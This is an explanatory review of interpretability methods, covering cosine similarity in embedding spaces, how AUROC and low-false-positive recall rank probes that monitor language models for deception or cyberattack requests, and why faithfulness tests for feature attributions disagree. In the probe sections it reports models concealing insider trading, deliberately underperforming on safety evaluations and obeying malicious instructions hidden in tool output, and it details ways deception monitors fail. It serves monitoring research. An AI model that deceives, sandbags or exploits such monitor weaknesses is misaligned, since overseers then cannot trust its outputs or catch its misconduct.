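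### The same model with different cosines

A deeper objection is that the coordinates may be arbitrary. Suppose a layer produces the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0, and the next layer multiplies them by a weight matrix. A researcher can triple the first coordinate and divide the weights applied to it by three without changing any output. This changes the activations to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

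Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made changes of this kind to small trained image classifiers. When the change stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but every prediction stayed the same.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that training can leave the scaling of vectors undetermined. They studied linear recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. One common training penalty depends only on the product of the learned user and item matrices. Stretching the item vectors and shrinking the user vectors to match doesn't change this product, so training doesn't favor one scaling over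 another. If the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

The cosines are unique under another common penalty, which applies to each matrix separately. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the most meaningful. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks.

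*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied that the problem is the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the vectors can't be stretched arbitrarily. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

This argument works for a large and varied set of items, but there are exceptions that the proof doesn't account for. If the only items were (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a stretch could turn them into (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Both would still have length 1, but their cosine would be −0.5 instead of 0.

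### Choosing an inner product for a language model

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that the same freedom exists at the end of a language model, where a token's logit is the dot product of the final activation and the token's vector. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every final activation by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine which inner product (the generalised dot product that defines lengths and angles) is the right one.

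Park and colleagues therefore add a principle: concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. They call an inner product with this property causal. They assume that one exists and that independent concepts are statistically independent across a random draw from the vocabulary, then derive the form it must take. The result leaves one free number per dimension, and they choose the simplest version:

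⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which is like standardising but also removes correlations between coordinates.

In a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly at right angles to each other under this inner product, but those for related concepts, such as verb forms, often weren't. Park and colleagues also used the inner product to turn differences between word vectors into steering vectors. Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't favour "King" over "king".

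*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) objects that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. They tested the method of a follow-up paper, which uses the same whitening, on Gemma-2B. Joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were concepts in an untrained matrix of random numbers. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022. A researcher should therefore expect a value near zero if there is no structure to find.

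Chance doesn't explain the larger values between related concepts in LLaMA-2, but shared words might explain some of them. If "walk", "walking" and "walked" had independent random vectors of equal length, the differences "walking" − "walk" and "walked" − "walk" would still have a cosine of about 0.5. The steering result is better evidence because it tests what the model does.

Researchers still use near-zero cosine similarities as evidence. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats them as a sign that two language concepts are approximately separable. To support that conclusion, the values need to be compared with those for made-up concepts.

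### Where in the model the vectors come from

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the freedom to rescale depends on where the researcher reads the activations. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector from one token and key vectors from others. Stretching the keys along some directions and shrinking the queries along them by the same factor leaves every attention score the same but can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine is arbitrary. RoPE, a common way of encoding positions, limits the permitted stretches but doesn't eliminate them.

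This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using cosines between keys to decide which ones to discard. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another:

*d*² = the average of (*q* · (*k*₁ − *k*₂))² over the queries *q*.

Any permitted stretch of the keys cancels out with the matching change to the queries.

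Cosines in the residual stream are less arbitrary. Stretching the queries and keys doesn't affect them. Most transformers also normalise the stream's scale before each block, so stretching the stream unevenly would usually change the outputs. Rotating the stream can leave the outputs unchanged, but it also preserves every cosine. Coordinates with large values can still dominate the cosine.

A defender of cosine could also argue that training produced one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but say researchers must check other training runs before generalizing.

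A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can have a low cosine even in the residual stream. Suppose the difference between the mean activations of two classes, a common choice of steering vector, is (10, 1), and the standard deviations of the two coordinates within each class are also 10 and 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the weights of the best linear probe are the differences divided by the variances, or (0.1, 1). The cosine between the probe and the steering vector is then 0.20. If the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, both vectors become (1, 1) and the cosine is 1.

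### Which uses survive?

Cosine similarity is a good default for encoders with well-spread variance, especially those trained to use it. It is also reasonable for comparing two directions of the same kind from the same layer of the residual stream, such as probes trained on two halves of a dataset. The baseline should come from directions found in the same way for unrelated concepts, since 1/√*d* is usually too low. If the result changes after standardising, it depends on the choice of coordinates, and the researcher needs a reason to prefer one version.

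A low cosine is weak evidence that two directions represent different concepts, and a high one doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested whether inputs with similar difference vectors needed similar steering strengths to make the target concept appear in the output. The correlation between the cosine and the difference in strength needed was −0.034, which was not significant. To find out whether two steering vectors have the same effect, researchers should therefore add each one to the model and compare the outputs.

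## Is the probe with the higher AUROC the better detector?

A probe's direction turns each activation vector into a single score, so a probe can also serve as an alarm that goes off when the score passes a threshold. Google, for example, uses probes to flag prompts that ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Most thresholds cause some false alarms. A probe that ranks cases well overall can still do badly at the thresholds where false alarms are rare enough for its users to tolerate.

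### What each score depends on

A deception probe flags an answer as deceptive when its score is above a threshold. Recall is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Both rise as the researcher lowers the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

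Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and AUPR is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A probe is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. For example, about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 should be positive.

| Measure | Needs a threshold? | Depends on how common positives are? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC | No | No |
| AUPR | No | Yes |
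| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Yes, set by the false alarms allowed | No |
| Calibration | No | Yes |

If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. When deception is this rare, a probe's probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose a researcher calibrates a probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, and the probe gives a new answer a 90% chance of being deceptive. If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive in use, the true chance is about 0.9%. Rescaling the scores can correct the probabilities without changing AUROC, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

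*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect when a language model calls a software tool incorrectly. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of calls that are incorrect, so the paper divides AUPR by that share to compare models. Random guessing then scores 1 on every model, but the maximum score still depends on the model's error rate. A perfect probe would score 11.4 on a model that gets 8.8% of its calls wrong, but only 6.3 on one that gets 16% wrong.

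Although most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.80, they raised many false alarms when set to catch 90% of the wrong calls. They also flagged about 34% of the correct calls on the largest models and 50–60% on models with about 8 billion parameters.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose two probes have ROC curves made of straight lines between points, each written as (false positive rate, recall). Probe A's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.60) to (1, 1), and probe B's runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90) to (1, 1).

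| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 60% | 10% |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 64% | 90% |
| AUPR, half of cases positive | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| AUPR, one case in 1,000 positive | 0.035 | 0.009 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7%. A is better below that rate and B is better above it. B has the higher AUROC because the region below 1% is a small part of the plot, where even perfect recall would contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC.

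Suppose the probes monitor 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. At a false positive rate of 1%, each probe raises 999 false alarms. A catches 60 deceptive answers and B catches 10, so about 6% of A's alarms are correct, compared with about 1% of B's.

Probe B has the higher AUPR when half the cases are positive, but probe A does when positives are rare. A researcher who computes AUPR on a balanced test set can therefore pick the worse probe for deployment, even though AUPR is often recommended for rare events.

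### Deception probes at low false positive rates

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of score in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using one dataset that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another of simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with the threshold set for 1% false positives, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

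The two results use different negatives. AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the evaluation datasets, while the 1% false positive rate is measured on chat data unrelated to deception. The probe could flag honest answers about fraud much more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive, and they don't consider it good enough for a robust defence.

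*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the test on the role-playing data and got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at a 1% false positive rate. That recall is below the 95–99% range, although the paper describes its results as matching the original ones.

Recall can also change sharply between two strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents working under pressure. The researchers replayed these records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. This probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the one in the role-playing replication but far lower recall at a 1% false positive rate, although the two studies used different data.

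### Reversals on the same data

The clearest comparisons keep the data fixed. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and compared using equally few negatives with using hundreds or thousands. The table shows the average effect of the extra negatives on the five probes with the highest AUROC.

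| Test data | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, as in training | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers, as in training | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 |

On the text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC but lowered recall. These differences are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the result inconclusive. In the other two rows, the extra negatives raised both metrics, but AUROC rose more on dishonest answers and recall rose more on emails.

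In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) took a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request and retrained it to optimise only the part of the ROC curve below 10% false positives. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the threshold for a 10% false alarm budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for a 5% budget cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that AUROC and recall at a given false alarm budget can move in opposite directions, but not that this kind of training reliably helps.

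Gao also compared monitors that use the text, the activations, or both to flag high-stakes requests. Each threshold came from separate calibration data, so the false positive rate on the test data (in brackets) could differ from the budget.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
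| Both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |

With the 5% budget, an AUROC difference of less than 0.02 corresponds to a 26-point difference in recall. With the 10% budget, the text monitor has higher recall than the activation monitor despite its lower AUROC. But the text monitor also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so its higher recall may reflect a looser threshold. Recall figures are comparable only if the detectors' actual false positive rates are similar.

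Thresholds can transfer even less well. In another of Gao's tests, the monitors predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Some thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7–20.0%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts but detected none of the 38 positive cases with a 5% false-alarm budget.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google's study of its own probes, scores detectors of cyberattack prompts by a weighted error rate instead of AUROC. The weight is 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a weight of 1.

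Of the 15 detectors scored both ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was simply prompted to classify the requests, came eighth under the old weights and first under the new ones. Its error rates were the same both times, because it has no threshold to adjust. The probe that ranked first under the old weights fell to sixth. An attention probe came third under the old weights despite missing 92% of the attacks in very long prompts.

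The study reports AUROC only on other datasets, so this isn't a reversal between AUROC and recall. It shows that replacing AUROC with a measure closer to deployment doesn't settle the ranking, because someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues disclose the change in weights and say they made it because the old weights led to extremely high rates of missed attacks. The change also made their probes look worse relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to improve their results. Many of the detectors were too close to rank confidently under either set of weights.

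### The case for reporting low false positive rates

The argument for reporting recall at low false positive rates comes partly from privacy research. Carlini and colleagues made it in 2021 for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a person's data was in a model's training set. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of the people in the training set with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its AUROC is 0.5005. Another attack with the same AUROC might do very slightly better than chance on everyone. The first attack exposes some people's private information, while the second exposes almost nothing about anyone. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting recall at very low false positive rates because it separates the two attacks.

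The analogy with AI monitoring is imperfect because a privacy attacker succeeds by exposing a few people, while a monitor that catches only a few attacks may still let through a disaster. The better reason for monitors to use low false positive rates is that positives are rare and reviewing alarms is expensive. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that if a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm.

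When reviewing alarms takes little effort, a higher false positive rate can be the right one to report. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was unsure. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. If a second detector can check a tenth of all traffic, probe B from the example is the better first stage because it forwards 90% of the positives, compared with 64% for probe A.

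Low false positive rates are also harder to measure. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent negatives. If the true false positive rate at some threshold is α, the chance that no negative in the sample exceeds it is (1 − α)^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below α, the researcher needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

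Calibrating a threshold takes at least 59 independent negatives for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, so the method set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Recall is also noisy when there are few positives. With 38 positives, each one changes recall by 2.6 percentage points. AUROC is usually more stable in small samples because it uses every pair of a positive and a negative.

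### When AUROC is the right measure

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, defend AUROC as a way to measure how well a model's activations separate lies from truthful answers, rather than as a guide to operating a lie detector. They argue that a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold suits this purpose, and they leave evaluation at strict false positive rates to future work.

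Their results show why AUROC should be read differently when judging a detector than when testing whether activations contain relevant information. They trained probes mainly on ordinary lies and tested them on cases where a model falsely denies knowing something hazardous. Logistic regression probes had an AUROC of 0.13–0.14, which makes them much worse than chance as detectors. But reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.86–0.87, so the activations do contain relevant information. A researcher needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the sign is wrong, and these may not be available when the probe is deployed as a monitor.

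Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at the default threshold of 0.5, which is a poor substitute for recall at a fixed false positive rate. On one dataset, a probe with an AUROC of 0.54 had a recall of 100%, while another with an AUROC of 0.76 had a recall of 91%. The first probe looks better by recall, but it must have flagged at least about 46% of truthful answers as lies. A probe that caught every lie while flagging fewer truthful answers would have an AUROC above 0.54.

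Even AUROC can understate how much information is present. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones and counts how often the harmful one scores higher. Suppose three harmful requests score 2, 4 and 6, and their harmless counterparts score 1, 3 and 5. The probe orders every pair correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.67 because some harmless requests outscore harmful ones from other pairs. No single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones well, even though the probe responds to the difference within each pair.

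### Does the probe detect the intended property?

A probe's scores can match the labels for reasons unrelated to the property a researcher wants to detect. For example, the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To test a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model was never trained on the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label.

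They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with accuracies of 97% and 92% has a selectivity of 5 points, while one with 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25 points. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy reversed the order of two layers in ELMo, an early language model. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech, but probes on the second were substantially more selective.

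Voita and Titov took another approach in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first batch of labels directly, both sides train a probe on it, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They repeat this with more and more data. With *K* possible labels, the total length is

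*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next batch of labels | activations, earlier batches),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first batch. A representation gets a short code if a probe can learn the property from it quickly.

Suppose a researcher sends 10,000 yes-or-no labels in batches of 100, 900 and 9,000. The first batch takes 1 bit per label. With activations from layer X, the second batch takes 0.90 bits per label and the third 0.25, for a total of 3,160 bits. With layer Y, they take 0.40 and 0.26, for a total of 2,800. The final probe does slightly better on X, but Y has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to predict the labels well. Voita and Titov found that accuracy often failed to distinguish trained models from randomly initialized ones, or real labels from random ones, while description length did better.

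Neither test protects against a shortcut in the data. An August 2026 audit examined a probe for whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed it. The probe was detecting the tag. A control task with random labels wouldn't have revealed this, because the tag did predict the labels. With the tag present, recall at 1% false positives would also have been perfect.

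Probes can also rely on writing style as a shortcut. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, the probes averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to detect deception after the style changed, but the original training data was too narrow for the probes to find it reliably.

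A probe's AUROC also depends on the kind of deception it is tested on. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), all five deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.948 on data like their training set. The best probe scored 0.992 on a test set where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive cases had identical answers and differed only in their instructions. No probe scored above 0.706 on role-playing, where the deception was in the answers themselves. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions given to the model during probe training explain 70% of a deception probe's performance. Changing those instructions can therefore matter more than a small difference in AUROC between two probes.

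AUROC can't show whether the model also uses the property. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. The August audit included a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 points.

A monitor doesn't need to pass that test, since a reliable warning sign is useful even if it causes nothing. But it should beat a detector that uses only the text. Gao notes that activations are computed from the model's input, so they can't contain information about a future action that isn't in that input, though they may make information that is there easier to extract. In the test with malicious instructions, adding activations to the text monitor didn't help. With the 10% budget, the monitors with and without activations made the same decision on every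 positive case.

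## Do tests of feature attributions agree on the better explanation?

Researchers use probes to test what a model's activations contain, and feature attribution to find which parts of an input led to a given output. An attribution method gives each part, such as a word or a pixel, a score for its contribution, which is negative if the part counted against the output.

Feature attribution methods differ in how they assign credit to parts of the input. Gradient × input multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes with it. LIME changes the input at random and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding each part of the input over many combinations of the other parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods, in which explanations of the same prediction had a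 median rank correlation below 0.5. Researchers therefore need faithfulness tests to choose between methods. Most tests remove or keep parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

### Five common tests

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for its original answer on input *x*, such as the probability of that answer.

| Test | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Average of (predicted change in *s* − actual change in *s*)² over many altered inputs | Lower |
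| Sufficiency | *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the selected words) | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the selected words) | Higher |
| Deletion | Average of *s* while removing pixels, most credited first | Lower |
| Insertion | Average of *s* while adding pixels to a blank image, most credited first | Higher |

For infidelity, researchers predict the change by multiplying each part's credit by how much that part changed and adding the results. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they usually select the few words with the most credit.

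Suppose an image has four pixels. If removing them in one method's order lowers the model's score to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion score is the average, 0.1. If another method's order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, its deletion score is 0.4, so the first method found the important pixels sooner.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the credits. Doubling every credit leaves both scores unchanged but can make infidelity much worse.

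### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues base their proof of rank reversals between infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a model with four input features, which here are words. The model scores 20 with all four words present. Removing only word 1 lowers the score by 12, only word 2 by 3, only word 3 by 2, and only word 4 by 1. The model's scores for some pairs are 1 for words 1 and 2, 7 for words 2 and 3, 6 for words 3 and 4, and 5 for words 1 and 4.

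Three explanations give the words different credits, and each selects its top two words.

| Explanation | Credits for words 1–4 | Selected words | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity favours A because, in this example, it removes one word at a time, and A's credits exactly match the effects of those removals. Sufficiency favours B because words 2 and 3 give the highest score when kept on their own. Comprehensiveness favours C because removing words 3 and 4 leaves only words 1 and 2, which score 1. Adding a word never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially unusual.

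Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because words interact. If each word added a fixed amount to the score, the two tests would always agree on selections of the same size, because removing a selection would lower the score by exactly the amount it adds when kept. But suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive prediction. Selecting only "great" gives perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because "superb" remains when "great" is removed.

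### Early evidence from an image classifier

Real networks can produce the same kind of conflict. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested four attribution methods on 10,000 images. They also included edge detection, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

One test altered the most credited pixels first, so a faithful explanation should make the classifier's confidence fall quickly. Another altered the least credited pixels first, so confidence should fall slowly. With the dataset's average colour as the replacement, gradient × input ranked first on the first test and last on the second. Edge detection was among the best on the second test, even though it doesn't use the classifier at all. It gives little credit to large areas of flat colour, and repainting those areas removes little that the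 classifier uses.

A third test correlated each pixel's credit with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Across images, the rank correlation between this test's scores and those from the test that removes the most credited pixels first was only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method.

Even a single test ranked the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. They used one small network and say their results show only that such inconsistency can occur.

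*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features in a language model by steering the model with each feature. For a linear probe, SHAP had a correlation of 0.256 on a test of the features' importance but −0.054 on a test of the direction of their effects, where the probe's own weights scored 0.410. A researcher who needs to know which way a feature pushes the output would therefore choose a different method than one who looked only at SHAP's importance score.

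### What does an explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests disagree because they check different claims. The paper describes each test by three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. It rewrites eight existing tests in this form, including these four.

| Test | Inputs compared with the original | What is assessed | Combined by |
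|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered versions | Error in the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Versions with random sets of parts replaced | Actual drop and total credit of the replaced parts | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | One version without the selected words | Drop in score | Nothing to combine |
| Insertion | Versions with more and more top pixels restored | Score | Mean |

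Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both test whether credits match changes in the score. But doubling every credit doesn't affect the correlation, so an explanation with the right proportions and the wrong scale passes the correlation test but fails the infidelity test.

They argue more broadly that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of words can be read as the claim that the prediction depends on those words or as the claim that they are enough to produce it. Either claim can be true when the other is false, so a more precise measurement wouldn't make the tests agree. The researcher has to decide which claim matters for how the explanation will be used.

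Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit decisions. US lenders that refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the model's default score by 4, but only together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

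Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The purpose of the notice does, however, favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold, since the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. The bank's researchers allowed for such a reference, but their illustration used a stronger profile.

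### Are some tests simply invalid?

A competing view is that tests disagree because some of them don't work. A model trained on ordinary sentences may never have seen one with half its words missing, so its score could drop because the input is strange, even if the missing words didn't matter. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) argues that scores from masked text therefore depend heavily on undefined behaviour, which can vary widely between models.

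*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found direct evidence of this problem. A model given completely masked text has no information, so it should do about as well as a classifier that always guesses the most common class, but normally fine-tuned models did worse. Fine-tuning on batches in which half the examples had between 0% and 100% of their words masked fixed the problem without reducing accuracy on normal text. However, the method requires this training, so it can't test explanations of a model that already exists.

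*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead uses a generator to rewrite the text, and finds that the altered inputs remain natural to the models. Another approach removes the credited parts from the training data and trains a new model. But Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that the retrained model is not the one the researcher wanted to explain.

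"Soft" tests try to limit the problem by keeping each word at random, with a probability equal to its credit. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods with high average credits. If one method's credits average 0.6 and another's 0.3, the first keeps twice as many words, so it can score better on sufficiency even if its credits rank the words no better. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's credits to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

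Unnatural inputs are a problem, but they can't explain all the disagreement between tests. Even if every combination of words in the four-word example were an ordinary input, the three tests would still rank different explanations first. The objection that unnatural inputs cause the disagreement is strongest when two tests check the same claim and differ only in how they remove a part.

### What replaces a removed pixel?

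When researchers remove pixels from an image, they have to replace them with something, such as black, the average colour or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this choice matters. It used 11 replacements to score 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier, and 9 to score 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. On both networks, the ranking of attribution methods by deletion changed substantially with the replacement. The paper shows the rankings in charts but doesn't give a number for how often two methods changed places.

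Two tests can disagree about which attribution method is better, even for a model with only two pixels. Suppose the model's output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second. Gradient × input ranks the second pixel higher, so it does better on this test. Darkening a pixel by 0.1 instead lowers the output by 0.3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second. The gradient alone ranks the first pixel higher, so it does better on that test.

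Picard and colleagues make a similar argument for linear models with added noise, where the best order depends only on the weights. (Their proof has the direction wrong, because their noise raises pixel values on average. Deletion would then favour altering the pixels with the smallest weights first.)

Insertion gave more stable rankings on the ResNet50, but that doesn't make it more reliable. About 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's training images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly natural images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it gives higher scores to methods that quickly make the image look normal again. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which earlier researchers had proposed as a more stable measure, didn't solve the problem either.

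Replacements that removed more information generally made the images less natural. A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, replacing that snow with newly generated snow changes little. Picard and colleagues propose optimizing an image until the network's next-to-last layer is close to zero, and using its pixels as replacements. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping images natural. That improvement doesn't show that the resulting ranking is correct, since nobody knows the true credits.

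### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit the difference between ordinary and edited text. They added a second classifier to a model to detect whether an input was ordinary text, only the selected words, or text with those words removed. The system used the original model on ordinary text. It gave the original answer a probability of 1 when it detected only the selected words, and 0 when it detected that they were missing.

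The table shows comprehensiveness on two datasets, film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Each explanation consisted of the 10% of words with the most credit.

| Method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
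| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

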